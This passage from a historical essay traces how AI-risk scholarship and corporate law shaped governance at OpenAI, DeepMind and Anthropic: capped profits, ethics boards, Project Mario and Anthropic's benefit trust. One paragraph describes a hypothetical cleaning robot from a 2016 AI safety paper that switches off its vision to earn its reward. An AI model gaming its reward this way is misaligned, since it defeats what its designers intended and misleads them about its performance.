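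Bostrom had also proposed a practical way for a company to keep such a promise. Under a "windfall clause", shareholders would receive profits as usual up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and anything above that would go to all of humanity. OpenAI's capped-profit arrangement of March 2019 similarly limited investors' returns and sent the excess to the nonprofit. However, OpenAI capped what each investor could earn, whereas Bostrom proposed a ceiling on the whole company's annual profit. OpenAI's excess would also go to an organisation that could decide how to use it, rather than to everyone.

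OpenAI later explained both the clause and the cap as ways of improving its own incentives. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in 2023, says that without a cap the company might be tempted to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. This reasoning resembles that of Armstrong and colleagues, since it treats danger as a result of what the winner stands to gain. OpenAI did not credit them, and it gave the explanation four years after the cap began, so the explanation is weak evidence of what anyone was thinking in 2019.

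The fullest academic work came after OpenAI's cap. EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* credits Bostrom with the idea and the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of his Oxford institute, with developing it. The earliest presentation it lists is a talk by Cullen O'Keefe in June 2019, three months after OpenAI adopted its cap. A short paper, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), followed that December. It defines the clause as an advance commitment to donate a significant part of any profits so large that a company could earn them only through a fundamental, economically transformative breakthrough in AI. The full report, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), came next. The later papers therefore cannot have been a source for the cap, though Bostrom's 2014 suggestion could have been.

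OpenAI may have influenced the Windfall Clause researchers instead. The 2020 report lists an OpenAI contact address for O'Keefe. The Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* introduces him as a research scientist in policy at OpenAI and an affiliate of the Oxford centre. *FHI Report*, an announcement of the report, says the team planned to work with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI over the following months. A reader could easily mistake the report for an independent academic proposal that happened to resemble what one company had done.

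Sharing the winnings also matters in the race model because it reduces enmity. In the openness paper, Bostrom argued that developers who expect a share of the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety. Bova, Mueller and Harack (2021) later modelled whether companies would join a windfall clause voluntarily. In their model, companies join more often when competition is more dangerous, and rarely want to leave even after learning how capable their rivals are. This suggests that a company could make such a promise out of self-interest, so OpenAI's cap is weaker evidence of idealism or scholarly influence.

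### Publishing less

Bostrom's paper on openness was partly a response to OpenAI. He observed that the recently announced company had openness "built into its brand identity", and said he knew of no academic work directly addressing the question. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) lists the OpenAI announcement, Alexander's essay and Bostrom's paper as parts of one discussion over the previous year. OpenAI acted first, Alexander criticised it on his blog, and Bostrom then wrote the academic treatment.

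Bostrom thought openness was mostly good in the short run, because more people could use the available software. He worried about the final stage of a race to superintelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the competitors, so the leader's advantage will probably be small. In the race model, a small lead means that Δ is close to zero. If making an otherwise finished AI safe takes six more months, a developer with a two-year lead can do the work and still finish first, but a developer with a one-month lead who did it would lose to someone less careful. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

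He quoted Musk's argument that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", and agreed that openness would make it harder for one small group to keep all the benefits. But he was not convinced that many AIs would keep each other under control. He pointed out that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet with them. AIs built from the same published code might also share the same fault.

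Bostrom concluded that developers should share their safety techniques, and be open about their goals and how they govern themselves. They could perhaps publish their science and code at first and stop when the critical time came. In the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its research but expected to publish less for reasons of safety and security, while it would become more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. This reproduces Bostrom's advice about timing and also his distinction between safety work and other research. The combination is more specific than a promise to benefit humanity, and in my view of the table's rows—

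all seven of them—it is the likeliest to reflect a direct debt.

Sutskever had told his co-founders in January 2016, before Bostrom's paper came out, that OpenAI should become less open as AI got nearer, so the paper could at most have supplied the point about continuing to share safety research. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to accept that point, since a company gives away little by publishing safety work. Bostrom thanked all three of DeepMind's founders for comments on the paper, but none of OpenAI's, so Hassabis, who had sent Musk a warning about openness that January, also had a chance to influence the academic version of the argument.

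OpenAI described its openness differently to different readers. It applied for tax exemption in September 2016, eight months after Sutskever's email. According to ABC News, OpenAI told the tax authority that year that regularly sharing its research with the public was "central to the mission". A charity has to show officials how it will benefit the public, and published research is an easy example to give.

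Bostrom had noticed a drawback in starting open and closing later, which is that if a company can stop publishing whenever it likes, its openness today does not guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI. OpenAI did not answer this in the Charter, but asked readers to rely on its stated duty to humanity.

### Cooperation and the Asilomar principles

OpenAI also promised in the Charter to "actively cooperate" with other research and policy institutions and to help create a global community to deal with AGI. The Asilomar participants had used the same phrase in their principle on avoiding races, under which teams developing AI should actively cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. In a separate principle, they called for cooperation, trust and transparency among researchers and developers.

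Despite the shared wording, the Asilomar principle is about rival teams and safety standards, while OpenAI's general promise mentions neither. OpenAI addressed rivals only in its stop-and-assist clause, which went much further than anyone at Asilomar had asked. People from AI companies also helped write the Asilomar list, so it is not a purely academic source. *Activism by the AI Community* counts more than a dozen sets of AI principles that followed it, so talk of cooperation was becoming routine by the time OpenAI published its Charter.

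### Shared authors and shared sources

Comparing these texts is a less reliable way to trace influence because the groups that wrote them overlapped. Paul Christiano commented on Bostrom's openness paper in 2016 and was working at OpenAI by March 2017. Brundage commented on the 2017 version and later worked on policy at OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation funded Bostrom's institute, was on OpenAI's board when it published the Charter. Any of them could have passed ideas between the two groups in conversation. An outside scholar may even have suggested a sentence of the Charter in the feedback that OpenAI mentioned.

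Similar passages can also come from a shared source. Armstrong and colleagues cited Good, Omohundro and Yudkowsky for the claim that AI could be extremely powerful and dangerous. An OpenAI founder who had read Yudkowsky's blog could have reached the same worry about a careless race without reading an Oxford report.

Bostrom and Sutskever independently noticed the same reason for a company to choose openness. In his 2016 paper, Bostrom pointed out that talented researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so a company may choose openness to hire them, whatever it thinks about the public good. Sutskever had already given this reason in his January email, which OpenAI did not release until 2024.

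## DeepMind's negotiations with Google over independent oversight

DeepMind's founders had to negotiate with a buyer, while OpenAI's founders could promise whatever they liked because nobody owned their company. Between 2013 and 2021, DeepMind's founders asked Google for an ethics board with power over their most advanced technology, then for a board with independent members, and finally for a company without shareholders. Each request would have taken some control from Google, and the founders kept asking for years, so the negotiations are fairly good evidence of what they wanted.

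The fullest account is Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind. Mallaby had long access to the founders, but they told him about many of these events years later, when they knew they had failed, so they may have remembered being more principled, or more naive, than they were. Hodson's 2019 article is a useful check because it came out during the talks, although most of his sources were anonymous.

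The table lists the founders' designs, along with two panels of outside advisers that DeepMind and Google tried in the same years. Alphabet is the parent company that Google's founders created in 2015.

| Design | Who would have held power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics board, agreed for the 2014 sale | A panel that included DeepMind's founders would control any AGI technology | It met once, in August 2015 |
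| Nine-member board | DeepMind, Alphabet and independent members would have three seats each | It never came into being |
| Global interest company | Directors would follow a charter, and there would be no shareholders | Google ended the talks in 2021 |
| Health review panel, 2016 | Unpaid experts could examine DeepMind's health work and speak publicly | Google took over DeepMind Health in 2018 |
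| Google's advisory council, 2019 | Outsiders could advise but not block anything | It collapsed within about a week |

### The terms of the 2014 sale

News of the sale came out on 26 January 2014. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that day that Google had agreed to establish an ethics board. The companies had not mentioned the board, and according to The Guardian, the public learned of it only through this leak.

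Hodson later reported that a contract backed the board, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior barristers in London drafted. The board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was created, and Google could not take over the company's intellectual property on its own. One source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. Google also agreed to keep DeepMind's work out of military and intelligence projects.

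The board thus had great power, but only over AGI, which did not exist. Google got the researchers at once and would have to give up control only if they built AGI. An executive who thought AGI was impossible, or decades away, could sign such a contract believing that Google was giving up little. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, probably took AGI more seriously, since he had said early in his career that he built Google solely to found an AI company. The agreement also postponed the awkward decision of whether a particular system was AGI.

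Hassabis discussed the board while DeepMind's systems were still learning to play Atari games. In remarks quoted by 9to5Google, he said people at Google needed to be aware of the possible downsides of advanced AI because "we are on the first rungs of the ladder."

It is less clear how much the board affected Hassabis's choice of buyer. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, in 2023 that the founders had made the board a condition of the sale. Jaan Tallinn, the early investor, told The Guardian that Google's offer was not the best financially and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board, though he did not know the details. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's history, gives other reasons. In its account, Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Facebook because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could not see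 that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing, and he chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

Both accounts can be true. The founders may have refused to sell to anyone who wouldn't accept an ethics board, and then chosen among the willing buyers based on computing power.

The sources also disagree about how strong DeepMind's bargaining position was. Hodson wrote that the company had plenty of cash and did not need to sell. The LessWrong review says that its money troubles were growing and that Peter Thiel was refusing to invest further by late 2012. If the review is right, Google's concession is surprising, because the founders were running out of backers.

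### One meeting at SpaceX

The ethics board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and never met again. Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended, and by December both were backing OpenAI. In a passage that *Book review* quotes, Mallaby writes that they listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard to "double-cross" Hassabis.

Emails from Musk's lawsuit show that he had already agreed to Altman's plan for a rival lab in June, so he cannot have got the idea from the August meeting, though he may have learned something useful there. This does not make his conduct look better, since he hosted a meeting about oversight of DeepMind when he already planned to compete with it.

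DeepMind had run into a practical problem with outside oversight. Overseers had to understand AI and care enough about it to give up their time, but in 2015 some of the people who qualified were also rich enough to start a competitor. Sharing more information with them would also give them more to use against the company.

In January 2016, a month after OpenAI's launch, a reporter from The Guardian asked Hassabis whether he would publish information about the ethics board. Hassabis answered, "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well". He added that its purpose at the time was to educate its members, and that nothing major had happened yet. By then the board had met once, and two of the people at that meeting had gone on to support a rival. A year later DeepMind still would not say who was on the board. A spokesperson explained that experts from outside AI needed a lot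 of time to learn the subject.

### Project Mario

The founders' later attempts to win independence from Google were code-named Project Mario. One design was a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed and each group voted together, either would need two of the three independents to win, so Alphabet could be outvoted on decisions about a company it had bought.

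Control of the board would then depend on who chose the independent members. If Alphabet could appoint two reliable allies, it would have the five votes it needed, and the board would be independent only in name. Google's executives, in turn, worried that outsiders who sympathised with the founders would give DeepMind control while Google kept paying its bills.

Unless Alphabet had signed away its rights as sole shareholder, it could also have removed the board's independent directors once they blocked something important. Under English law, a sole shareholder can normally dismiss a company's directors and rewrite its rules. The founders' next design would have solved this problem, though that may not have been their reason for proposing it.

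They called it a "global interest company". It would have been a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form common among charities and clubs. Such a company has members instead of shareholders, and each member promises a small fixed sum, often £1, towards its debts if it closes. Alphabet would therefore have had no shares to sell and no shareholder's vote to use against the directors. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that the company would have had to consider everyone its decisions affected. Its charter would have included an ethics and safety mission for developing AGI, and it could have spent "vast amounts" of its income on scientific and social projects.

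The proposal for a global interest company went much further than the 2014 agreement, under which an ethics board would have taken control of one technology at some future date. The new structure would have immediately taken all of DeepMind out of Google's ownership, leaving Google as a funder and presumably a customer.

The founders also looked for money elsewhere. Mallaby reports that at the Asilomar conference in January 2017, Hoffman, who had helped to fund OpenAI after attending the SpaceX meeting, pledged $1 billion to support their plan. The pledge made a threat to leave Google more believable, but leaving would still have been risky because DeepMind was expensive to run. According to Hodson, it lost £282 million in 2017 (roughly $360 million at the time), so Hoffman's money would have lasted less than three years even if costs had stopped rising.

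The negotiators got as far as a term sheet, a summary of a deal's main points, under which Google would provide $15 billion over ten years. That averages $1.5 billion a year, about four times DeepMind's loss in 2017. The founders, who wanted to leave Google, were asking it for fifteen times as much as their most generous outside backer had offered.

Google's executives could object to this on financial grounds, whatever they thought about AI safety. Google had bought DeepMind for about $600 million and was covering its losses. Under this plan, it would pay far more for a company it no longer owned. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's chief financial officer, had a reputation for cutting projects that lost money, and Hodson reports that researchers privately wondered whether DeepMind would be "Porated".

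The attitude of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, mattered more. *Book review* reports considerable tension between him and Hassabis around 2017. It summarizes Mallaby as saying that Pichai was somewhat short-sighted about AI, and that Google's founders understood its future better but were not involved enough to make up for this. Yet a far-sighted Pichai might have been just as unhelpful. AI had to be very important to justify spending $15 billion on it, but if Hassabis convinced Google that it would transform the world, Google would have been foolish to let its best AI laboratory go.

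### Two panels of outsiders

While these talks went on, DeepMind tried outside oversight on a smaller scale. In February 2016 Suleyman started DeepMind Health, which developed an app called Streams to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. The work required confidential hospital records, so he set up an Independent Review Panel. Its members included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and Donal O'Donoghue, a professor who had led kidney care policy for the National Health Service. The panel first met in June 2016 and planned to meet quarterly and publish an annual statement. Suleyman told The Guardian that its members would be unpaid, have no contracts, and be free to speak publicly.

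Mike Bracken, a panel member, resigned in December 2017. People familiar with the episode told Hodson that he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than real oversight. He had asked Suleyman, who scoffed, to give its members the powers of non-executive directors. DeepMind told Hodson it had "no recollection" of this. Julian Huppert, the head of the panel, replied that its members' freedom to speak made it more radical than an ordinary board, whose members have a duty of confidentiality.

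Huppert had a point, because a director who objects to a decision often has to do so in private. But public criticism works only if the company cares about it and it comes in time. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and five days later news broke that it would absorb DeepMind Health. The partner hospitals had three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind said that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent, so the move did not clearly break the promise, but the panel had no vote on which company would be responsible for keeping it.

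If the anonymous account of Bracken's request is accurate, Suleyman refused to give his own overseers the kind of power he wanted Google to give DeepMind's. He may have had good reasons, but his refusal suggests that Google's executives were not the only ones reluctant to share control.

The other panel was the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which Google announced in March 2019. Its members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who had both written about the ethics of AI, so here at least scholars of the subject had a formal role, though a modest one. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that the council had no legal power to block a technology or to investigate beyond its remit, and that it depended on what Google and DeepMind chose to show it.

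The council closed before it could advise on anything. Google had appointed Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Critics objected to her remarks about gay and transgender people and campaigned for other members to resign. Suleyman recalled that the council had taken two years to set up and lost about half its nine members within a week. He called this "a complete travesty", because he thought oversight on behalf of the public had to include people whose views most Google employees disliked. The critics argued that a seat on the council was an honour and a form of influence, and that Google should not have given either to James.

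### The end of the talks

Suleyman believes that this episode also ended the plan for a global interest company. He told 80,000 Hours that Alphabet's executives "just got cold feet" because they expected the same thing to happen to a larger and more independent body. Their reluctance is understandable, since the council had caused so much trouble without having any power, and the new body would have controlled AGI.

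The dates make it unlikely that this was the whole explanation. The council collapsed in April 2019, but DeepMind didn't tell its staff that Google had called off the talks until late April 2021, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Executives who had decided in 2019 would not have needed two more years, although they might have let the talks drag on to avoid losing DeepMind's staff. Suleyman also had a personal reason to remember the council as decisive, since he had worked on it for years and blaming its critics is more comfortable than concluding that Google was never going to agree.

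CSET's *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from a Georgetown University research centre, described the result as the end of DeepMind's pursuit of an independent legal structure and more control over its research. The Verge reported that a council made up mostly of senior Google executives would now oversee DeepMind's work. It is unclear what became of the 2014 ethics board. DeepMind told The Verge that it had "explored different structures" over the years and was proud to have operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support. *Announcing Google DeepMind* (Hassabis, 2023) told staff that April about a merger with Google Brain, Google's other main AI group, in which DeepMind also lost its separate status.

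### Where the designs came from

DeepMind's founders wanted oversight for different reasons. Legg's thesis shows that he feared human extinction and knew the literature on it before the company existed. The 2014 agreement fits his concerns well, since it dealt with AGI rather than privacy or jobs.

Hassabis shared some of that fear, but he had his own idea of how to avoid disaster. *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but thought that a "singleton" offered the best chance of safe AI. He imagined elite scientists working together in a secluded research centre until they had built a safe superintelligence. "Singleton" is Bostrom's term for a world in which a single agency makes the most important decisions, so the idea seems to show the influence of Oxford philosophy, though the word may be Mallaby's choice and not Hassabis's. Mallaby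 himself traces the idea to the Manhattan Project and to *Ender's Game*, a novel about a gifted boy whom the military trains on a space station, and neither is an obvious model for outside oversight.

Suleyman was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board, according to the LessWrong review, but he was not the founder who owed most to research on existential risk. He had left Oxford University to help start a telephone helpline for young Muslims, then worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London. In 2023 he told 80,000 Hours that the "obsession with superintelligence" had been a serious distraction, and that people in government stopped listening when they heard about paperclips. He preferred to talk about misuse, and about AI giving small groups or even individuals powers like those of a state.

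This division wasn't clear-cut. Suleyman attended a 2011 conference on machine intelligence at Oxford, where people passed around a sheet of paper to record when they expected AGI. In 2023 he still counted himself part of "the AGI safety community." He had access to Bostrom's circle, and his low opinion of talk about superintelligence may have hardened over the years.

Little is recorded about academic advisers. Suleyman said that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, visited DeepMind almost every week for years. Suleyman was not sure how much effect the visits had and did not consider them "a practical oversight mechanism". Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the model of the AI race, collaborated with DeepMind on how to interrupt a learning system safely (Future of Life Institute, *Participants & Attendees*, 2017). That research was technical and had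 no bearing on who should control a company. DeepMind also hired Iason Gabriel, an Oxford political philosopher, after a friend urged him to apply in 2017 (Baird, *'There's this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?'*, 2026). It opened a research unit on ethics the same year. None of these people is known to have designed any of the structures.

Bostrom's comments to The Guardian in January 2017 are mild evidence that he did not design the ethics board either. He defended DeepMind's silence about the board, saying that doing it well was more important than doing it quickly. But he said he did not know what was involved inside Alphabet and could not think of another small group that had set up such a mechanism when a large company bought it. If the idea had come from the academic literature, he would have been among the people most likely to recognise it.

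Hoffman made his pledge at a conference that same month. The participants included Bostrom; the legal scholar Ryan Calo; the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who studied the global politics of AI; and Kate Crawford, who studied discrimination and accountability in data systems. Suleyman's assistant also attended. Nobody has credited these scholars with commenting on the plan, though any of them could have done so informally at the conference.

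Lawyers have a stronger claim than Bostrom to have shaped the design. Hodson credits the barristers with drafting the 2014 agreement, though he does not name them. The name "global interest company" also closely resembles "community interest company", a British legal form available since 2005 to businesses that serve a community and restrict what they pay out to owners. Many of these companies are limited by guarantee. Suleyman had worked with charities and in London government, so he could easily have known about them, and he or his lawyers may simply have widened the community to the whole world. No published account confirms this, but it explains the name and the legal form better than anything in Bostrom's work. Any academic influence on the design was probably indirect, through legal scholars' long argument about corporate purpose.

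### Hassabis's verdict on governance

Hassabis eventually gave up on this approach. He told Mallaby that safety is not about governance structures, and that taking part in the decisions matters more. Suleyman made a similar argument to 80,000 Hours about his next company, Inflection AI, which he co-founded with Hoffman. Because Inflection built advanced models, it was included when AI companies agreed to voluntary safety commitments at the White House in 2023.

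The meeting at SpaceX partly supports Hassabis's view. The ethics board had a strong contract behind it, and better voting rules would not have stopped Musk from backing a rival. The 2019 council collapsed over its membership before anyone could test its procedures. Governance structures depend on the people in them, and DeepMind and Google had trouble finding people who were knowledgeable, free of conflicts of interest and acceptable to everyone else.

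The designs that would have taken the most power from Google, the nine-member board and the global interest company, were never set up. The health panel could only talk, the council could only advise, and the ethics board's main power would begin only with AGI. This history shows that Google would not give up control, but DeepMind never had independent directors, so we can't tell from it whether they would have made its work safer. Suleyman's explanation was that "power doesn't want that". This is a reason oversight is hard to get, but Hassabis too readily takes it to mean that oversight would not work.

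Suleyman was also pessimistic about academics doing the job. He had supported proposals for university researchers to audit models, but pointed out that a doctoral student who learned a company's secrets might soon join a competitor. He preferred commercial security testers, who have a financial interest in keeping secrets but can still report publicly whether a company meets a standard. He did not explain why a tester would risk losing a large client by criticising it.

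Influence inside a company has its own weaknesses, because the company can change who holds which role. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind and became its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the unit and reports to Pichai. Hassabis described the change as his own decision, to give himself time for "the big picture", and he also became Alphabet's chief scientist, so he may still have a good deal of influence. But he no longer has day-to-day control, and his remaining influence depends on Pichai listening to him.

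Jeff Dean, his colleague and Google's chief scientist for AI, left with an arrangement closer to what DeepMind's founders had wanted. He started a public benefit corporation called Discovery Loop, with Google as an investor, and said it might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests. Google is evidently willing to fund an AI company it does not own, though it can let go of a new company with a few famous researchers much more easily than the laboratory that makes its main AI models.

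In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports. Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, but would later have to pass the tests before they could sell in the United States. The body would answer to the government, so Google could not cancel it as it had cancelled Project Mario. Hassabis wants independent members to hold a majority of the seats on its board, up from the third they would have held on the board that DeepMind's founders once proposed to Google.

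## Anthropic's founding and its governance in legal filings

DeepMind's founders had to ask their owner for independent oversight, but Anthropic's founders had no owner when they started in January 2021, so they could choose a legal form before looking for investors who would accept it. They also left a better legal record. A Delaware company must file its certificate of incorporation with the state, and one that wants to sell shares to the public must describe its governance to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can punish it for misleading investors. Such filings are good evidence of how the founders arranged power but poor evidence of where the ideas came from, because the lawyers who write them have no reason to credit anyone.

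### Leaving OpenAI

In late December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with a handful of colleagues. The company said it expected their new project to focus less on products and more on research. This is the earliest public account of their plans, though it came from OpenAI and not from them.

Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2022 that the founders had wanted to make a focused research bet with a small group who shared a view of AI safety. Dario Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that two beliefs had set the group apart: models would keep improving with more computing power, and scale alone would not give them good values. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, he denied that they had left OpenAI over its deal with Microsoft or because they disliked selling products, pointing out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3,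 OpenAI's 2020 large language model. He thought it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to pursue your own with people you trust.

These accounts are consistent, but the people who gave them were by then running a competitor, and little of what the founders wrote to each other in 2020 is public. The accounts describe a disagreement about direction and trust between colleagues who already worried about safety, and nobody in them credits a book or a philosopher with the decision to leave.

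The papers they published before leaving are a better guide to what they believed. In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Amodei, Olah and their co-authors used a cleaning robot to illustrate several kinds of accident. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, for example, it might switch off its own vision. They wrote that such accidents can be discussed without invoking superintelligence, and so treated a worry they shared with Bostrom and Yudkowsky as an ordinary engineering problem. A year later Amodei and Tom Brown, another future founder, worked with Paul Christiano and DeepMind's Shane Legg on a way to train systems from human judgments. People chose the better of two short clips, and the system learned to predict their choices and used the predictions as its reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices.

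"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), which Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led, probably did more to determine what kind of company they needed. It measured loss, or how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and found that loss falls steadily as training uses more computing power:

loss ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

Ten times as much computing power reduces the loss by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). The trend held over a very wide range, so anyone who expected it to continue could predict that better models would mainly require more money. Researchers who wanted to study the most capable models would have to raise that money, which would be hard for a charity that could not sell shares. OpenAI's founders had reached a similar conclusion in 2017.

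The founders also knew the research on fairness. The 2020 GPT-3 paper, which Brown, Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote with others, has several pages on bias by gender, race and religion. Clark and Amodei had contributed to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI with researchers from Oxford and Cambridge. Amanda Askell, who had written about cooperation between AI companies while at OpenAI, soon joined Anthropic. The group therefore had access to nearly all of the academic debate. But none of these papers proposes a structure for controlling an AI company, so they can explain the founders' research programme and some of their motives, but hardly any of Anthropic's governance.

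They also do not fully explain why the founders wanted a new company. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, adding a third team usually makes disaster more likely, though the founders could have hoped to make their rivals more careful.

### The wording of the certificate

Anthropic's founders registered it as a public benefit corporation. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, the company explains that its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation.

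The law gives directors considerable freedom in how they strike this balance. If they turn down a profitable contract because they think it dangerous, shareholders will find it harder to sue them than they would at an ordinary company. If they accept the contract, few people can challenge the decision, because Delaware lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over the balance. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. People outside the company whom its AI might harm have no such right. The form therefore helps directors who already want to be careful, but does little to restrain the rest.

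The founders had to name a public benefit, and they later changed its wording. The programmer Willison (2026) compared copies of the certificate that Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, had obtained from Delaware. In 2021 Anthropic promised to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 said "for the long term benefit of humanity", and the 2026 registration statement uses almost the same words.

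The new wording could reflect longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is one of our most important moral tasks. Philosophers at Oxford had developed the view, and several of Anthropic's founders and early investors moved in circles that took it seriously. But companies also use "long term" when asking shareholders to be patient, and nobody at Anthropic is known to have explained the change.

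The earlier wording, in the 2021 certificate, probably came from Delaware's statute, which lists "cultural" and "technological" among the effects that can count as a public benefit. Neither version mentions safety, extinction or a race between companies, which would be odd if the founders were trying to write Bostrom's ideas into law.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023

The founders recognised a weakness in the certificate. It specified what directors should weigh, but investors would normally choose the directors. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to give directors "the requisite accountability and incentives" to balance profit against public benefit when their decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. At the end of a funding round in 2023, it amended its certificate to create a new class of stock, Class T, for a body of five trustees.

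The fullest legal account from that time is the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by John Morley of Yale Law School and David Berger and Amy Simmerman, partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini. It describes an uncommon kind of Delaware trust called a purpose trust, which has an aim instead of beneficiaries. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust has no one in that position, so its founders must decide who can enforce it. Anthropic gave this right to itself and to stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough, but not to the public, whose interests the trustees are meant to consider.

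Class T stock gives the trustees no financial benefit. Its main value is the right to elect directors, which Anthropic phased in. The trustees would first choose one of five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company reached certain fundraising targets. They would also get advance notice of some important decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example.

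By 2026 the board had seven seats, four of them for the trust to fill. The business ethicist Kingston dates the trust's majority to 14 April, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. This was ahead of Anthropic's promised deadline of September 2027. But another of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and according to loops his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The certificate let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For about five months the trustees had the right to a majority and did not use it. There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic stopped them, but the trust's majority is a rather fragile safeguard because it works only when every seat is full.

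Shareholders could also change or abolish the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could alter it without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority would grow with the trust's power. Anthropic called the trust an experiment, so it is sensible to have a way to correct it. Fortune (2026) reported that an academic paper comparing Anthropic with OpenAI called this power a "kill switch", though the paper still described Anthropic's structure as the better of the two.

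Outsiders could not tell how hard it was for other shareholders to override the trust. Loops found no provision for an override in the certificate. Converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trustees' consent, so the override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have limited whom the trustees could appoint.

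### Lawyers and AI researchers as sources of the design

Most parts of this structure came from company law. Delaware already recognised purpose trusts and public benefit corporations. Newspaper companies have used special shares that elect a majority of directors, and the family behind the New York Times Company elects about 70% of its board this way. Lichtenberg (2026) also makes the newspaper comparison in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

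Law professors also took a direct part in setting up Anthropic's governance, which no scholar is known to have done for DeepMind's boards. TIME reported in 2024 that Noah Feldman of Harvard Law School had been an outside consultant on Anthropic's earliest governance. Feldman had earlier proposed the Oversight Board that reviews Facebook's decisions about what users may post. In a 2016 history of the business trust, Morley argued that trusts had long done much of what people credit to corporations. A scholar with that background would naturally think of using a trust to control a company. Berger and Simmerman's firm, Wilson Sonsini, appears as Anthropic's counsel in the 2026 registration statement, so their account is expert but probably not impartial.

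The influence of AI research is easier to see in the trust's purpose. The phased schedule makes sense if the stakes will rise sharply within a few years. The rule requiring advance notice before anyone transfers a capable model fits Bostrom's and Alexander's worries about dangerous AI reaching careless hands, and a newspaper trust would never need it. Of the four tests, AI-risk research passes the one on access, and it matches these two features moderately well. Corporate law explains the rest at least as well and usually better. The same lawyers might have designed much the same trust to protect a newspaper or a nature reserve.

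Law scholars are still interested in Anthropic's governance. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and the law professor Roberto Tallarita discuss the registration statement as an experiment in corporate governance.

### From charity and AI risk to law and economics

The choice of trustees is separate evidence of influence, because Anthropic's board chose the first five, and those trustees and their successors chose the rest. The table lists everyone who had served as a trustee by late October 2026.

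| Trustee | Served | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Security policy; earlier a researcher at Bostrom's institute |
| Paul Christiano | 2023–24 | AI alignment research |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 to January 2026 | Global health charity |
| Zachary Robinson | 2023 to January 2026 | Effective altruist organisations |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Since 2023 | Global health charity; earlier at GiveWell |
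| Richard Fontaine | Since 2025 | National security |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | Law, government and AI policy |
| Ben Bernanke | Since July 2026 | Economics and central banking |
| Christopher Stubbs | Since October 2026 | Physics and scientific advice to government |

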